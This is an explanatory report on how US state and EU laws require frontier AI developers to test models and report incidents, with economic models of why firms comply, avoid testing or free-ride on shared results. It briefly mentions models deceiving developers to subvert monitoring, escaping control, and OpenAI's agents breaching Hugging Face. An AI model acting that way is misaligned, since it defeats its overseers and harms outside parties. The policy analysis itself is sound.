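# How AI developers respond to compulsory safety testing and incident reporting

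## What must AI developers test and report, and what is a testing pool?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the largest general-purpose AI models. For years these companies decided for themselves how to test new models for severe dangers, such as expert help with a biological weapon or an unsupervised attack on computer networks. They also decided whether to tell anyone when a model did something it shouldn't have. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on both testing and reporting. Some proposals go further and would have rival developers share testers, costs or lessons from their failures in what might be called a testing pool.

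The three American state laws set the same threshold. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has additional duties.

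A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a model getting out of its test environment and engineers stopping it before it damages anything. Free-riding means benefiting from other people's effort while contributing less than one's share. A developer free-rides if it uses its rivals' test results and incident reports to fix its own model but does little testing or reporting itself.

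### Assessing, admitting outside testers, and reporting

A law can impose one of these duties without the others. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, mostly requires developers to assess themselves. The statute, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write and publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. The developer must then follow its own framework. The law sets no minimum test or pass mark, so how much the developer has to do depends on what it commits to in the framework.

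Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself, a large developer sends the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models that only its own staff use. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports. The wording "any assessment" raises a problem described in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold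 and Llerena, 2026), which warns that when a reporting duty depends on an assessment with no required minimum, a company has reason to assess less rigorously or not at all. California reduces this problem by requiring the developer's framework to cover internal use, but does not remove it.

California requires large AI developers to describe their approach to using outside testers and to disclose how far those testers were involved, but it does not require them to use any. A developer that used none could presumably comply by saying so. Illinois goes further with Senate Bill 315, which requires annual third-party audits of large AI developers. It is the first US law to mandate such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

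The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, would require an auditor to determine whether the developer substantially complied with the framework and transparency rules, and to assess its internal controls. The developer would hire and pay the auditor, who could see unredacted documents but would not have to run any experiments on a model. New York has no audit requirement yet, although a bill in the New York State Senate would add third-party verification.

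The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a true testing duty. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with standardised protocols and adversarial testing. In adversarial testing, testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show compliance, adds independent outside evaluation, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one that a developer has already shown to be safe enough.

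Incident reports can be very short by comparison. California's reporting form has four elements: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to.

### The reporting duties compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
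|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed 6 July 2026 | In force for general-purpose models |
| Who must report | Frontier developers (more than 10^26 operations) | Same threshold; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same threshold | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
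| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of incident |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (24-hour notices: an appropriate authority) | An office in the Department of Financial Services (24-hour notices: an appropriate authority) | Emergency management agency and Attorney General (24-hour notices: an appropriate authority) | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
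| Do lessons reach other firms? | No direct duty; anonymised yearly report to Legislature and Governor from 2027 | No direct duty; anonymised yearly report to Governor and legislative leaders from 2028 | No direct duty; anonymised state report | No direct duty |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million per violation, large frontier developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large frontier developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large frontier developers only | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

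The New York cells in the table follow the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the codified text in its *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill into law, as Springfield Business Journal showed. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the 72-hour deadline and the two recipients for Illinois. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary from before the signature, lists the penalties. Under the version the Senate passed, registration starts on 1 January 2027 and the first framework and audit duties start a year later.

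California's 15-day reporting period is much longer than New York's 72 hours, but when each period starts may matter as much as its length. California's starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company whose engineers are still arguing over what a model did could maintain that it has not discovered one yet. New York leaves less room for that claim, because its 72 hours also start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

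The maximum state penalties are low. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* records that the legislature cut New York's from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The European maximum rises with a company's worldwide turnover, and would be €300 million on turnover of €10 billion.

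All frontier developers must report incidents, but the states' civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up that has trained an enormous model but sold very little would therefore not face these penalties if it failed to report.

New York also has a registration rule that bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day.

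In all three states, reports go to the government rather than to other developers. California's emergency office may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, federal bodies or state agencies, and they are exempt from public-records requests. California's yearly report contains anonymised, aggregated information and excludes trade secrets and anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois has a similar report with similar exclusions. With so few developers in the field, an engineer at a rival company may learn little from such a report about what to fix.

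### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
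4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* carries over a definition of "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting lost share value. The incident must take one of three forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

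Under this wording, a foreign intelligence service's theft of the weights of the world's most capable model would not by itself be a critical safety incident in any of the three states if nobody was hurt. Neither would a loss of control that engineers contained in time. A near miss counts only if it meets every element of the deception category. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents met the test.

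They object partly because a developer must decide whether a model deceived it, or whether the model's behaviour points to greater catastrophic risk, before the duty to report arises, when often only an investigation can establish either. They would instead require developers to report what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, whether or not it caused harm. This wider trigger would bring in more reports and more false alarms. Arnold and Llerena answer that such a brief report would be little burden to file, and that legislators can keep narrow triggers for more onerous disclosures.

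The EU's trigger is broader in some respects, since serious environmental harm or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations can qualify without a minimum of 50 victims. But it also mostly applies only after harm has occurred. The main exception is in the code of practice, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights.

California's law uses a second, slightly wider definition for its whistleblower rules. Under this definition, the theft of weights counts if it leads to property damage, and the model need not be above the computing threshold. This protects more employees but does not expand the list of events a developer must report.

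### Federal bills and the White House accord

No federal statute imposes comparable duties. In an explainer of 16 September 2026, CNA found no general federal requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Older rules cover some incidents. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice to people whose personal data a breach exposes. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. But if a company sees something alarming in an internal test, with no breach and no injured customer, it may not have to report it under any of these rules.

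The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. It would keep the 10^26 threshold and set a 72-hour deadline for reports to the Commerce Department. Developers would have to report loss of control and unauthorised access to weights even if no harm followed, so the bill would cover many near misses that the states leave out. The largest developers, around five companies, would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation for ongoing assessment. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

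The bill would also override state law on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors list the California, New York and Illinois acts among those affected. Each of these acts already lets a developer satisfy the state's reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard, though Illinois also requires equivalent audits.

CNA reported that senators were considering separate measures in September, including a "duty of care" under which the Commerce Secretary could seek evidence that companies were taking precautions. None of these federal efforts had displaced the state laws by 10 November 2026, when Ziosi said the federal government was still grappling with the questions that California had begun to answer.

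On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord has no legal force, so a signatory that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps political displeasure, but no fine under it.

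### What a testing pool could share

"Testing pool" has no settled legal meaning, and none of the laws in the table defines it. It is a useful term for any arrangement in which several developers share testers, test suites, money or results under common rules. Developers may share only one of these, and the incentives differ considerably depending on which one.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, have each already examined models from more than one developer. But each developer agrees its own terms with them, so they are more like a shared supplier than a pool. Under the state laws, giving a third party access to a model primarily for evaluation does not count as deploying it. A developer could therefore give a pool's testers access to an unreleased model without having to file the reports required at release.

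A shared test suite is a set of tasks or questions that every member runs on its own models. One example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, though it mostly covers everyday harms rather than catastrophic ones. The EU code of practice endorses sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure only in its preamble, which is not binding.

When developers share results, each learns what the others have found. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its member firms had agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. This agreement is probably the closest thing to a standing pool of results. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published their findings. Governments support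 this kind of exchange in other fields. California's emergency office, which receives the AI incident reports, pays for the state's public bodies to join a national centre for sharing information on cyber threats, but the offer is not open to AI developers.

Developers that pool money pay for tests jointly. A developer's stand-alone cost is what it would pay to meet the same testing duty by itself, and a member whose share of the bill exceeds that cost would do better outside the pool. The Frontier Model Forum has a voluntary fund for safety research, paid for by its founding companies and philanthropists.

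None of the four laws in the table requires a developer to join any of these kinds of testing pool. An Illinois developer can meet its audit duty with an auditor that no rival uses. The closest requirement is a shared fee. New York will charge large frontier developers pro rata shares of what it costs the state to administer the RAISE Act, and a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without paying. The money will fund a regulator's office, with staff to receive and review reports, but no tests. The Senate-passed Illinois text has a similar charge.

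## When does it pay a firm to comply?

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for failing to report a critical safety incident. Whether the fine makes a developer report depends on how much it would lose by reporting and how likely anyone is to discover an incident it didn't report. The standard way to analyse such choices is the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime and punishment, in which a person weighs the gain from an offence against the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the probability of being caught and punished, so a 10% chance of a $50 million fine is an expected penalty of $5 million. A company that cared only about money would break the rule if it stood to gain more than that.

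Becker also advised authorities to raise fines and inspect less, an argument that *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) restates. Inspections are expensive, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. An authority that doubles the fine and halves the number of inspections keeps the expected penalty the same and spends half as much on inspections. It can keep raising the fine and cutting inspections until the fine reaches the most the offender can pay. The advice is useful only where the law allows large fines, which the American state laws on frontier AI do not.

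### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

Suppose a developer has discovered an incident that the law requires it to report. Reporting is the cheaper choice if

C < p(F + L)

It pays a developer to report an incident when the cost of reporting, C, is less than the expected cost of silence, p(F + L). C includes regulatory scrutiny, product delays and any legal liability that the report creates. p is the probability that someone discovers the silence, F is the fine, and L is everything else the developer loses on discovery, such as customers.

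Suppose a report would delay a developer's new model at a cost of $20 million, and assume for now that L is zero. A $1 million fine would not make the developer report, because even if discovery were certain, it would be paying $1 million to save $20 million. The European Union's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a developer with a turnover of $40 billion. With a fine that large, reporting pays once the probability of discovery exceeds about 1.7% (20 divided by 1,200).

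But these are legal maxima, and a developer that expects a lenient regulator will use a lower figure. If it expects a penalty of a tenth of the European maximum, reporting pays only if the probability of discovery exceeds 16.7%. If it expects a hundredth, or $12 million, it stays silent whatever the probability.

The table keeps the cost of reporting at $20 million and varies the other figures, all of which are illustrations rather than estimates.

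| Fine (F) | Other losses on discovery (L) | Reporting pays if the probability of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | None | Never pays |
| $1 million | $20 million | 95% |
| $1 million | $200 million | 10% |
| $12 million | None | Never pays |
| $120 million | None | 16.7% |
| $1.2 billion | None | 1.7% |

In the second row, discovery brings the fine plus the same scrutiny and delay that the developer hoped to avoid by not reporting. The developer would still report only if discovery were nearly certain. In the third row, discovery also drives away customers, and a one-in-ten chance of discovery is enough to make the developer report. Under the state laws, a developer's decision therefore depends much more on L than on the fine.

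L is hard to estimate. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) cites a finding by Cavusoglu and colleagues that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach. For a company worth $100 billion, that would be $2.1 billion, far more than a $1 million fine. But the figure comes from ordinary companies some years ago, and it measures the cost of bad news about security rather than the cost of hiding it. If a report becomes public, the fall in value is part of C and gives the company a strong reason not to report. When reports stay confidential, as they do in California, the company risks that fall mainly if it hides an incident and gets caught.

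The probability p is the product of several probabilities. Someone outside the company has to learn of the incident, the authority has to show that it met the legal definition, and the authority then has to decide to impose a fine. If the chance of discovery is 30% and the authority fines one in three of the incidents discovered, the chance of a fine is 10%. Bad publicity requires only discovery, so a company can suffer the resulting loss L without paying the fine F.

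An incident is most likely to be discovered when it has a victim outside the company. On 16 July 2026, Arnold and Llerena recount, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were behind it. OpenAI could hardly have expected the attack to go unnoticed. When a model deceives its engineers inside the laboratory, there is no outside victim, and the incident may never become public unless an employee speaks up. The incentive to report is therefore weakest for near misses, which outsiders are also least likely to learn about in any other way.

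The states have done more to lower the cost of complying (C) than to raise the fine for not complying (F). If filing California's short form cost a developer $50,000 in legal fees and delayed nothing, a $1 million fine would make reporting worthwhile once the chance of being fined (p) exceeded 5%. The developer would face the $20 million cost only if the report prompted awkward questions. It therefore has little reason to illegally withhold a report, but good reason to write one that meets the legal minimum and invites no questions.

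### A smaller fine for firms that own up

A company that reports an incident under the state laws pays no fine for doing so. Kaplow and Shavell studied a different arrangement, similar to the leniency programmes that some regulators run, in which a company that admits a violation pays a modest fine for certain, while one that stays silent risks a large one.

Suppose the fine for an unreported violation is $50 million and the authority inspects 10% of companies, so a violator that stays silent faces an expected penalty of $5 million. If the fine for a reported violation is $5 million or slightly less, the violator does at least as well by reporting. Deterrence stays the same, since a company deciding whether to commit the violation expects to pay about $5 million whether or not it would report.

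The authority saves money because it no longer needs to inspect the companies that have reported. Suppose there are 100 companies, 40 of them violators, and the authority inspects one in ten at $1 million per inspection. It would spend $10 million without self-reporting and $6 million if all the violators reported. Companies that dislike risk also gain, because they face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one. Kaplow and Shavell mostly write about individuals who choose to do harm, but they show that the result also holds when harm happens by chance, as when a firm takes precautions against a pollution leak and has to report any leak that occurs. An AI developer that has an unexpected incident is in much the same position as that firm.

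Kaplow and Shavell also consider violators who report but understate what they did. Their solution is to keep inspecting some of the companies that report, but less often the more they admit. Suppose the maximum sanction is $100 million, and reporting costs a company $10 million for the worst kind of incident and $4 million for a minor one. Their formula then gives an inspection rate of 10% for companies that stay silent, 6.25% for those that report a minor incident, and zero for those that report the worst kind. A company that reported the worst kind of incident as a minor one would pay $4 million and face a 6.25% chance of paying another $96 million. Its expected cost would be $10 million, the same as if it had reported honestly. If the authority never inspected companies that report, every company that had an incident would report a minor one.

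Mistakes by inspectors make this harder. If they miss 40% of violations, the expected penalty in the first example drops from $5 million to $3 million, and the fine for admitting a violation has to drop with it. Inspectors of AI developers could easily make such mistakes, because deciding whether a model "deceived" its developer is much harder than finding a chemical in a river.

The result also depends on the authority being able to set how much a firm loses by confessing. For an AI developer, most of that loss comes from delay and scrutiny rather than a fine. With a maximum fine of $1 million, a 10% chance of punishment and no other losses, the expected penalty for silence is $100,000. A developer that would lose $20 million by reporting will not confess even if the fine for confessing is zero, unless the state pays it $19.9 million. Kaplow and Shavell rule out such rewards in their main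 model, but note that allowing them might increase welfare further.

Kaplow and Shavell's main argument for self-reporting is also weaker when there are few firms. An authority that oversees five developers saves little by skipping one or two inspections, unless each inspection is very expensive. Legislators want AI incident reports mainly for the information in them, but Kaplow and Shavell assign no value to that information in their calculation.

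### Auditing firms that may not know

Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators know what they have done. But companies often fail to notice security breaches, and Laube and Böhme's model allows for this. It has a regulator and two firms whose computer systems are connected, so a breach at one can spread to the other. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. The regulator decides how often to audit, and can use one firm's report to help the other protect itself.

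Laube and Böhme measure all costs against the direct cost of a breach, which they set at 1. The sanction for an unreported breach is also 1. If reporting costs a firm 0.2, in paperwork and lost reputation, the firm reports once the probability of an audit reaches about 17%. The general formula is

minimum audit probability = cost of reporting ÷ (cost of reporting + sanction)

This is the earlier inequality with L equal to C, because a firm whose failure to report is discovered bears the cost of disclosure as well as the sanction. With the $20 million delay and the $1 million fine, the formula gives the 95% in the second row of the table. If the regulator never audits and reporting costs anything, no firm reports.

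In the model, auditors find every breach at the firms they audit, but they cannot tell whether a firm concealed a breach or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme assume that firms miss 20% of their breaches, and a firm pays the sanction for these too if an audit finds them. This gives firms a reason to look harder for breaches, though it seems harsh on an honest firm with poor monitoring. A companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), finds that firms with a duty to report spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some ways of enforcing the duty shift spending back towards prevention.

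The regulator does best to audit just often enough to make firms report, or not to audit at all. Less frequent audits can lead firms to spend more on security but produce no reports, while very frequent audits push security spending above the level that is best for the two firms together. Laube and Böhme conclude that enforcing the duty to report reduces total costs when breaches spread easily, reporting is cheap, firms detect most of their breaches, and the authority gives other firms useful advice.

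The American state laws seem to do poorly on the last of these conditions, since they do not require the authorities to pass lessons on to other developers. In Laube and Böhme's model, a report that the authority does nothing with only adds costs. But the model includes only the two firms' costs, so it leaves out harm to the public, which is the main reason for AI incident laws, and the benefit of a government that understands the technology better. It is more useful for working out when firms will report than for deciding whether California should want them to.

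### When it pays not to look

A developer has to report only what it knows about, so it can avoid reporting a problem by not looking for it. Shavell analysed this incentive in 1994, and he and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky applied the analysis to dangerous products in 2012. They argued that companies investigate more when they can keep bad findings private.

In a hypothetical case, a safety test costs $3 million and has a 20% chance of finding a hazard. Finding the hazard is worth $30 million to the developer, which can fix it before release and avoid later lawsuits and repairs. Without a duty to disclose, the test has an expected value of $6 million (20% of $30 million), which is more than it costs, so the developer runs it.

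Suppose the law requires the developer to disclose any hazard it finds, and that disclosure costs it $20 million. Finding the hazard is now worth only $10 million to the developer, and the expected value of the test falls to $2 million, so the developer does not run it. The developer has broken no law, but nobody learns about the hazard, and the public is worse off than it would have been without the disclosure requirement.

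This assumes that a developer that finds a hazard would obey the duty to report it. It might instead hide the result. If the expected penalty for doing so is $1 million, finding the hazard is still worth $29 million, so the developer tests, fixes the problem and tells no one. A higher expected penalty makes testing less attractive, and above $15 million the developer stops testing. It would disclose a hazard it had already found only if the expected penalty were more than $20 million, but at that level it doesn't test, so in this example no fine for silence, however large, leads to a report.

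The numbers are favourable to the argument, and a few changes to them would reverse its conclusion. If knowing about the hazard were worth $50 million to the developer, the test would pay for itself even with the duty (20% of $30 million is $6 million). Developers have commercial reasons to find many kinds of fault, since customers will not pay for a model that leaks their data. The incentive to stay ignorant is strongest for hazards that would mainly hurt other people, because the developer gains little by fixing them. Catastrophic misuse by a stranger is one such hazard, unless the courts would make the developer pay for the harm.

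An obvious remedy is to make the test compulsory. In the example, running the test and disclosing the result leaves the developer $1 million worse off on average than not testing, so an expected penalty of slightly more than $1 million for skipping the test would be enough to make it run one. An authority can also verify that a test took place much more easily than it can establish what a company's engineers knew. The authority would still need a way to stop the developer from hiding the result, such as an outside tester who also sees it.

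The law also has to specify how good the test must be. Suppose the developer could satisfy the rule with a superficial test that costs $500,000 and has a 2% chance of finding the hazard. That test would leave the developer only $300,000 worse off on average, so the developer would choose it. California's duty to summarise "any assessment" of internal models has this weakness.

Arnold and Llerena want the law to set a minimum, but would also let companies anonymise and combine their reports so that a company is not worse off for having searched thoroughly for problems. Reporting this way would lower the cost of disclosure. If that cost fell from $20 million to $10 million in the example, the test would be worth $4 million to the developer, who would run it without being required to.

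Arnold and Llerena credit METR with a related argument for periodic reports. When an assessment is due just before a release, each extra day of testing may delay the product, so the developer has a reason to rush. A report due on a fixed date, regardless of release plans, weakens that incentive and saves staff time. For the most severe incidents, Arnold and Llerena still want a rapid response, if necessary a simple notice with the details to follow. A fixed date does not ensure quality, however, because without a minimum standard a developer could file a thin report on time every quarter.

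### Testing without a power to stop the release

A developer might run a good test, publish an alarming result and release the model anyway. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) examine this possibility in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release an AI system to everyone or beta test it by releasing it to a limited group of users. A larger group makes the test more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer decides whether to release the system widely or withdraw it.

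The developer considers the harm to itself but not the harm to everyone else. Imagine a population of 100 people. The system is worth $50 to each person who uses it, and the developer can charge that full amount. Each user also causes $1 of harm to every one of the 100 people and $1 of harm to the developer, for a total of $101, about twice the benefit. Even if a test measures this harm perfectly, the developer releases the system because it earns $50 per user and bears only $1 of the harm.

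Economists normally suggest making the developer pay for the harm, through a tax or legal liability. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks. If the developer is more optimistic, it expects to pay less than the regulator thinks it will, and releases systems that the regulator would hold back. A tax on the expected harm, paid in advance, could correct for this optimism, but the regulator would need to know what the developer believed, and the developer would claim to be pessimistic if that lowered its tax.

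Under the proposed scheme, the regulator limits the first release to a test group of a certain size when uncertainty about the harm is high. It then looks at the results and either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's private beliefs, because it controls the decisions those beliefs would otherwise affect. The scheme also works when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, whereas liability after the event fails in that case.

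None of the four laws on frontier AI requires this kind of approval before a model's release. The closest equivalent in the American proposals is the FRONTIER Act's emergency power to suspend a model.

The result depends on some generous assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues judge welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so blocking a useful system out of excessive pessimism never counts as a mistake in the model. Test results are public, so the developer cannot hide them. The test has no fixed cost and disclosing the findings does not hurt the developer, so it has no incentive to stay ignorant. The developer wants to test on too many people because it ignores the harm that the test does to others, so the regulator sets a maximum size for the test. The model offers no solution to the opposite problem, in which a frontier developer tries to skip an expensive laboratory test.

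The recommendation has also changed a great deal since the first version. In their 2023 working paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles assumed that the developer and society agreed about the risks, but let the developer choose how novel its system would be. More novel systems were more useful and more uncertain. Regulatory approval was not enough, because developers would bear only part of the harm from approved systems and so still built systems that were too risky. Compulsory testing alone was not enough either. Full liability achieved the best outcome, and if developers could not pay more than their revenue, compulsory testing combined with liability came close. Neither policy required developers to get permission to release a system.

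By the March 2025 version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) had introduced private disagreement about the risks and replaced liability with the two-stage approval scheme, and the 2026 version keeps both changes. In these newer versions, the developer has already designed its system and no longer chooses how novel to make it. The model therefore leaves out, without answering, the 2023 objection that relying on approval does not stop developers from building overly risky systems.

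## Why would firms free-ride on shared tests and incident reports?

Guerreiro and colleagues model a single developer. Having several developers adds another problem, because one company's test results and incident reports can help rivals that paid nothing for them. If OpenAI finds a prompt that bypasses its model's safeguards, a variation on it may well work on Anthropic's and Google's models too.

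In a hypothetical testing pool of five developers, each can contribute a thorough test or a candid incident report that costs it $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of the five, including itself. If only one contributes, it spends $10 million and gets back $4 million in value, a loss of $6 million, although the group gains $10 million overall. If all five contribute, each spends $10 million, receives $20 million in value and is $10 million better off.

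But each developer can do even better by leaving the work to the other four. It then receives 16 and pays nothing, while the others gain 6 each. Whatever its rivals do, a developer is 6 better off if it doesn't contribute, and if all five act on this, nobody gains anything. Economists call this a public-goods problem, which arises whenever a contribution costs more than it is worth to the contributor but less than it is worth to the group.

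Developers will run many tests even if rivals can free-ride on them. If a test is worth more to a developer than it costs, perhaps because it prevents leaks of customers' data, the developer will run it anyway, and its rivals may benefit too. The shared pool is more likely to lack tests for dangers that worry every developer a little but none enough to pay for the test alone.

Dealing with the same five companies year after year can discourage free-riding. Suppose they all stop contributing for good once anyone fails to contribute. A developer that fails to contribute gains 16 this year instead of 10, and nothing afterwards. It does better to keep contributing if it values each year's gains at 37.5% or more of the previous year's. This threat works only if the others can tell who has contributed. People in laboratory versions of the game often contribute without any threat, but companies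 may not.

### When the benefit goes to a competitor

Now suppose each rival also uses what it learns to win some customers from the contributor, costing it 1 per rival. A contribution then costs 14, and a developer that contributes alone loses 10 instead of 6. If all five contribute, each still gains 6, but the pool is harder to sustain because the threat now works only if each developer values each year's gains at least 62.5% as much as the previous year's. If the loss exceeded 2.5 per rival, the five would be better off without the pool, even if it made the public safer.

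How much a developer loses by sharing depends on what it shares. A warning about a hacking group that attacks every AI company reveals little about the developer. A report that a model learned to hide its intentions from its developer's monitoring could reveal how the developer trains its models, and rivals' sales staff could quote it to customers.

### Compulsory contributions

A law could fine developers that don't contribute. In the original example, any expected penalty above 6 would be enough if the authority could tell a good contribution from a poor one. The authority can easily check that a report arrived or that a company sent someone to a meeting, but it will find it much harder to check whether the company put its best engineers on the test or left out the most embarrassing result.

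Suppose a developer can satisfy the law with a token report that costs 2 to prepare and is worth only 0.2 to each of the five developers. If the expected penalty for filing nothing is 7, a full contribution leaves the developer 6 worse off and a token one 1.8 worse off, so all five file token reports. Each spends 2 on its own report and gains 1 from the five reports combined, so all of them comply but end up worse off than they would be with no law and no sharing.

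A pool can avoid some of this by having its own staff run the same tests on every member's model. Members then can't do the tests badly, but they could still give the testers a weaker version of the model or withhold what they know about where to look for problems.

### What models of cybersecurity found

Companies in other industries have faced a similar choice about computer security. In the late 1990s, the US government began encouraging them to set up information sharing and analysis centres to warn each other of attacks and weaknesses. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled such sharing in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). They found that companies that share information each spend less on security, but can still be better protected because each also benefits from the others' spending. Without further incentives, however, each would try to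 use the others' information and withhold its own.

A simplified case with two companies shows why. Each wants $100 worth of protection, and if they share, every dollar one spends gives the other 50 cents' worth. Without sharing, each spends $100. If both share, each has to spend only about $67, because the other's spending supplies the remaining $33. If one company stops sharing but continues to receive, the other goes back to spending $100. That gives the free-rider $50 worth of protection, so it spends only $50. If both stop sharing, each spends $100 again.

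In Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model, sharing information benefits a company as long as the others reciprocate. It doesn't always make the companies more secure, because they may cut their own security spending so much that the shared information doesn't make up for it.

Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, companies compete on price, and better security attracts customers. Sharing is risky because leaked information about a breach can hurt the company that provided it. But a company that shares more has a reason to spend more on security, and vice versa. They also found that sharing is worth more to larger companies and to those whose products are close substitutes.

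Competition made sharing less attractive in the five-developer example because developers there lose customers when rivals learn from them. The finding about substitutes differs because Gal-Or and Ghose's companies win customers by being more secure. Real AI developers probably face both effects. A bank that buys a coding assistant wants one that attackers can't hijack, while a chemist may switch models if one keeps refusing legitimate questions.

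### Paying firms for accurate warnings

The preprint *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models banks that share information to catch money launderers, but whose customers punish them for being vigilant. A launderer who moves money through several banks may look innocent to each of them. In the model, each bank trains a detection system on its own transactions and sends the system's parameters, but no customer records, to a coordinator that averages them. A regulator uses the combined system to decide which accounts to freeze.

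Every bank benefits from better detection, but each pays for the investigations of its own customers, and its parameters may reveal something about its business to competitors. A bank therefore has a reason to understate the risks it sees and rely on the others' warnings. Competition strengthens this incentive, because customers who dislike delays and frozen accounts can move to a less vigilant bank.

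The banks with the best data of their own gain the least from joining a shared system. If one of them leaves, the system becomes less useful to the rest, and others may follow. A testing pool could lose the developer with the best in-house testers in the same way.

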